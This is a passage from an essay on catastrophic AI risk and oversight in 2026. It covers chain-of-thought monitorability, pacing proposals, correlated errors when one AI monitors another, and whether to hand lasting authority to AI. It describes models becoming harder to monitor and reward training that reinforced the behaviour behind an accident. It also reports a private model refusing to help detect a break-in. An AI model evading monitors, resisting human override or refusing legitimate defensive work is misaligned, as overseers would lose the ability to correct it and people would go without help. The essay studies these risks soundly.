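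Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which lets monitors check it for signs of trouble. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little control over what they wrote there. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that some kinds of training can increase this control, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that the most capable models are becoming harder to oversee.

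This somewhat supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because a safeguard that works on today's models may work less well on the next ones. But researchers noticed the trend while they could still measure it, which is the kind of early warning that gradual deployment should provide.

Companies have also begun placing outside assessors inside their laboratories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving six METR staff much the same access as employees. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other groups. Assessors who can see a model before release might have connected the observation in May with the alert in June. They are more independent than the panel that reviewed the Large Hadron Collider, most of whose members worked at CERN, but the companies still choose them and can remove confidential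 material from their reports.

There are also proposals to slow AI development. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to do this. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

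OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, so

perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and about 0.76 for when models began to solve open mathematical problems. Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which means that the later models were, on average, about as uncertain as if they were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

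Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each laboratory measures this on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores. The measure also covers only the first stage of training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability because of later training. Kaplan warned that limiting only the first stage would push companies towards more training by reward, which might be more dangerous. His warning seems well founded, since OpenAI found that training by reward had reinforced the behaviour behind the July accident.

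According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a different kind of limit, in which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. AI already does some of the work of developing new AI, and he fears a cycle in which each model builds the next without people understanding the process. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has delayed training its newest model by at least six weeks.

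If each AI model must wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there can be at most 26 successive generations a year, however fast AI research becomes. A wait of 60 to 90 days lowers that limit to between four and six. Like any pause, the wait helps only if people learn from it, and 14 days is probably too short to study a new model properly, let alone change how the next one is trained.

Whether measures like these are enough depends largely on whether the main danger is operator error or unexpected results. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes to Amodei the "operational excellence" theory that careful management can make AI safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic could probably solve the problem if that theory were right, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the difficulty is much deeper.

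Even an excellent company can't control what others do. Perrigo reports that models anyone can download are thought to be three to six months behind the best private ones, and that users can sometimes remove their safeguards. If the leading companies paused, less careful people might therefore have similar systems within a few months.

### Fewer errors, shared faults

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes between an AI that fails at something people want and one that succeeds at something they don't want. Greater ability should make the first less common, but it could make the second worse. Driverless cars provide the best evidence so far about the first.

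Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A driverless car doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted. When engineers correct a mistake, they can correct it in every car, while human drivers have to learn most of these lessons individually.

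In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a Californian freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused freeway rides across the country. When a person drives into a closed road, other drivers can stay on the freeway, but cars with identical software might all make the same mistake in the same situation.

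The mileage also provides little evidence about rare situations. Under the rule of three, a kind of crash that had never happened in 270 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles.

As with the 1,000 laboratories, shared faults can lower the total risk, but they are most dangerous when AI systems are supposed to catch one another's mistakes. Suppose a technician makes a dangerous error once in 100 jobs, and a colleague independently misses one such error in 100. An error then gets past both in one job in 10,000. Now suppose AI systems that each fail 82% less often replace both people.

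| Who does the job and who checks it | Chance that an error gets past both |
|---|---|
| Two people, independent errors | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two AI systems, independent errors | about 1 in 310,000 |
| Two AI systems, a tenth of errors shared | about 1 in 5,500 |
| Two AI systems, all errors shared | about 1 in 560 |

Individually, the AI systems are far better than the people, but as a pair they are safer only if they share less than about 5% of their errors. People share errors too. For example, four reviews missed the same fault in the Large Hadron Collider's magnets. But two copies of one model are likely to share far more. Developers often use one AI to monitor another, so they would benefit from choosing a monitor with different training and keeping some checks that don't use AI.

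AI can also help after an accident has begun. According to Perrigo, Hugging Face said it could detect the July break-in only by using a Chinese model that anyone can download, after a private model had refused to help. Leading private models generally refuse questions about hacking to avoid helping criminals, and in this case that safeguard made an accident harder to stop.

### AI as a lasting safeguard

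A civilisation with dangerous technology has to stay careful for centuries, but people grow used to warning signs, forget why rules exist, and let institutions collapse. An AI system could keep applying the same standard after a thousand uneventful years. If it also kept working while governments fell, it could keep precautions in place between one safety regime and the next, when most of the long-run risk may arise.

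Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make an institution stable for millions of years or more. Engineers could store the institution's goals in many places and repair any copy that no longer matched the rest. For example, if each of three copies independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a given year, the chance that at least two are corrupted that year is about three in a million. The same method would also preserve any mistake in the original goals.

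The system would also have to deal with inventions that nobody foresaw. With fixed rules, it might overlook a new danger comparable to mirror bacteria. If it could change its rules, they might drift away from what people had agreed to. A wrong judgement would also apply everywhere at once. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a missile warning that turned out to be false, but a system built to act on that warning would have had nobody in his position to question it.

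Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people could lose control gradually, without any disaster, by handing over more and more decisions to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. Under the broad definition, this would itself be an existential catastrophe. People can delegate decisions without losing control as long as they can still replace the system and run things without it. But they would have to keep practising how to do so, as aircraft carrier crews keep training, and they would see little reason to practise if the system had worked well for a century.

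Some of the disagreement is about how large the risks are. Suppose the risk under human control is 1% per century, and handing authority to AI would cut it to 0.01% per century but carry a one-off chance of going permanently wrong.

| Choice | Humanity's future intact after 10 centuries | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control | 90% | 37% |
| Handover with a 1% chance of going wrong | 99% | 98% |
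| Handover with a 10% chance | 90% | 89% |
| Handover with a 50% chance | 50% | 50% |

Over 100 centuries, even a handover with a 50% chance of failure looks better than keeping control. But people could also wait and make the handover safer. Another century under human control would carry a risk of only about 1%, so waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered the handover's chance of failure from 10% to 9%. If the risk were 20% per century, waiting a whole century would be more dangerous than the handover itself, but waiting a decade would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of failure from 10% to below 8%.

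The case for an early handover is therefore strongest for people who think humanity is in great danger now and AI is already nearly trustworthy. The July accident and the decline in oversight are evidence against the second belief. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

People could give AI much of the work without giving it the final authority. It could watch for outbreaks, check laboratories' safety records and advise against dangerous experiments, while people kept the power to overrule or replace it. This would reduce the risk less than a perfect guardian would, because people would still sometimes ignore good advice, as the staff who received the June alert did. But a mistake in the AI's goals would be much easier to correct.
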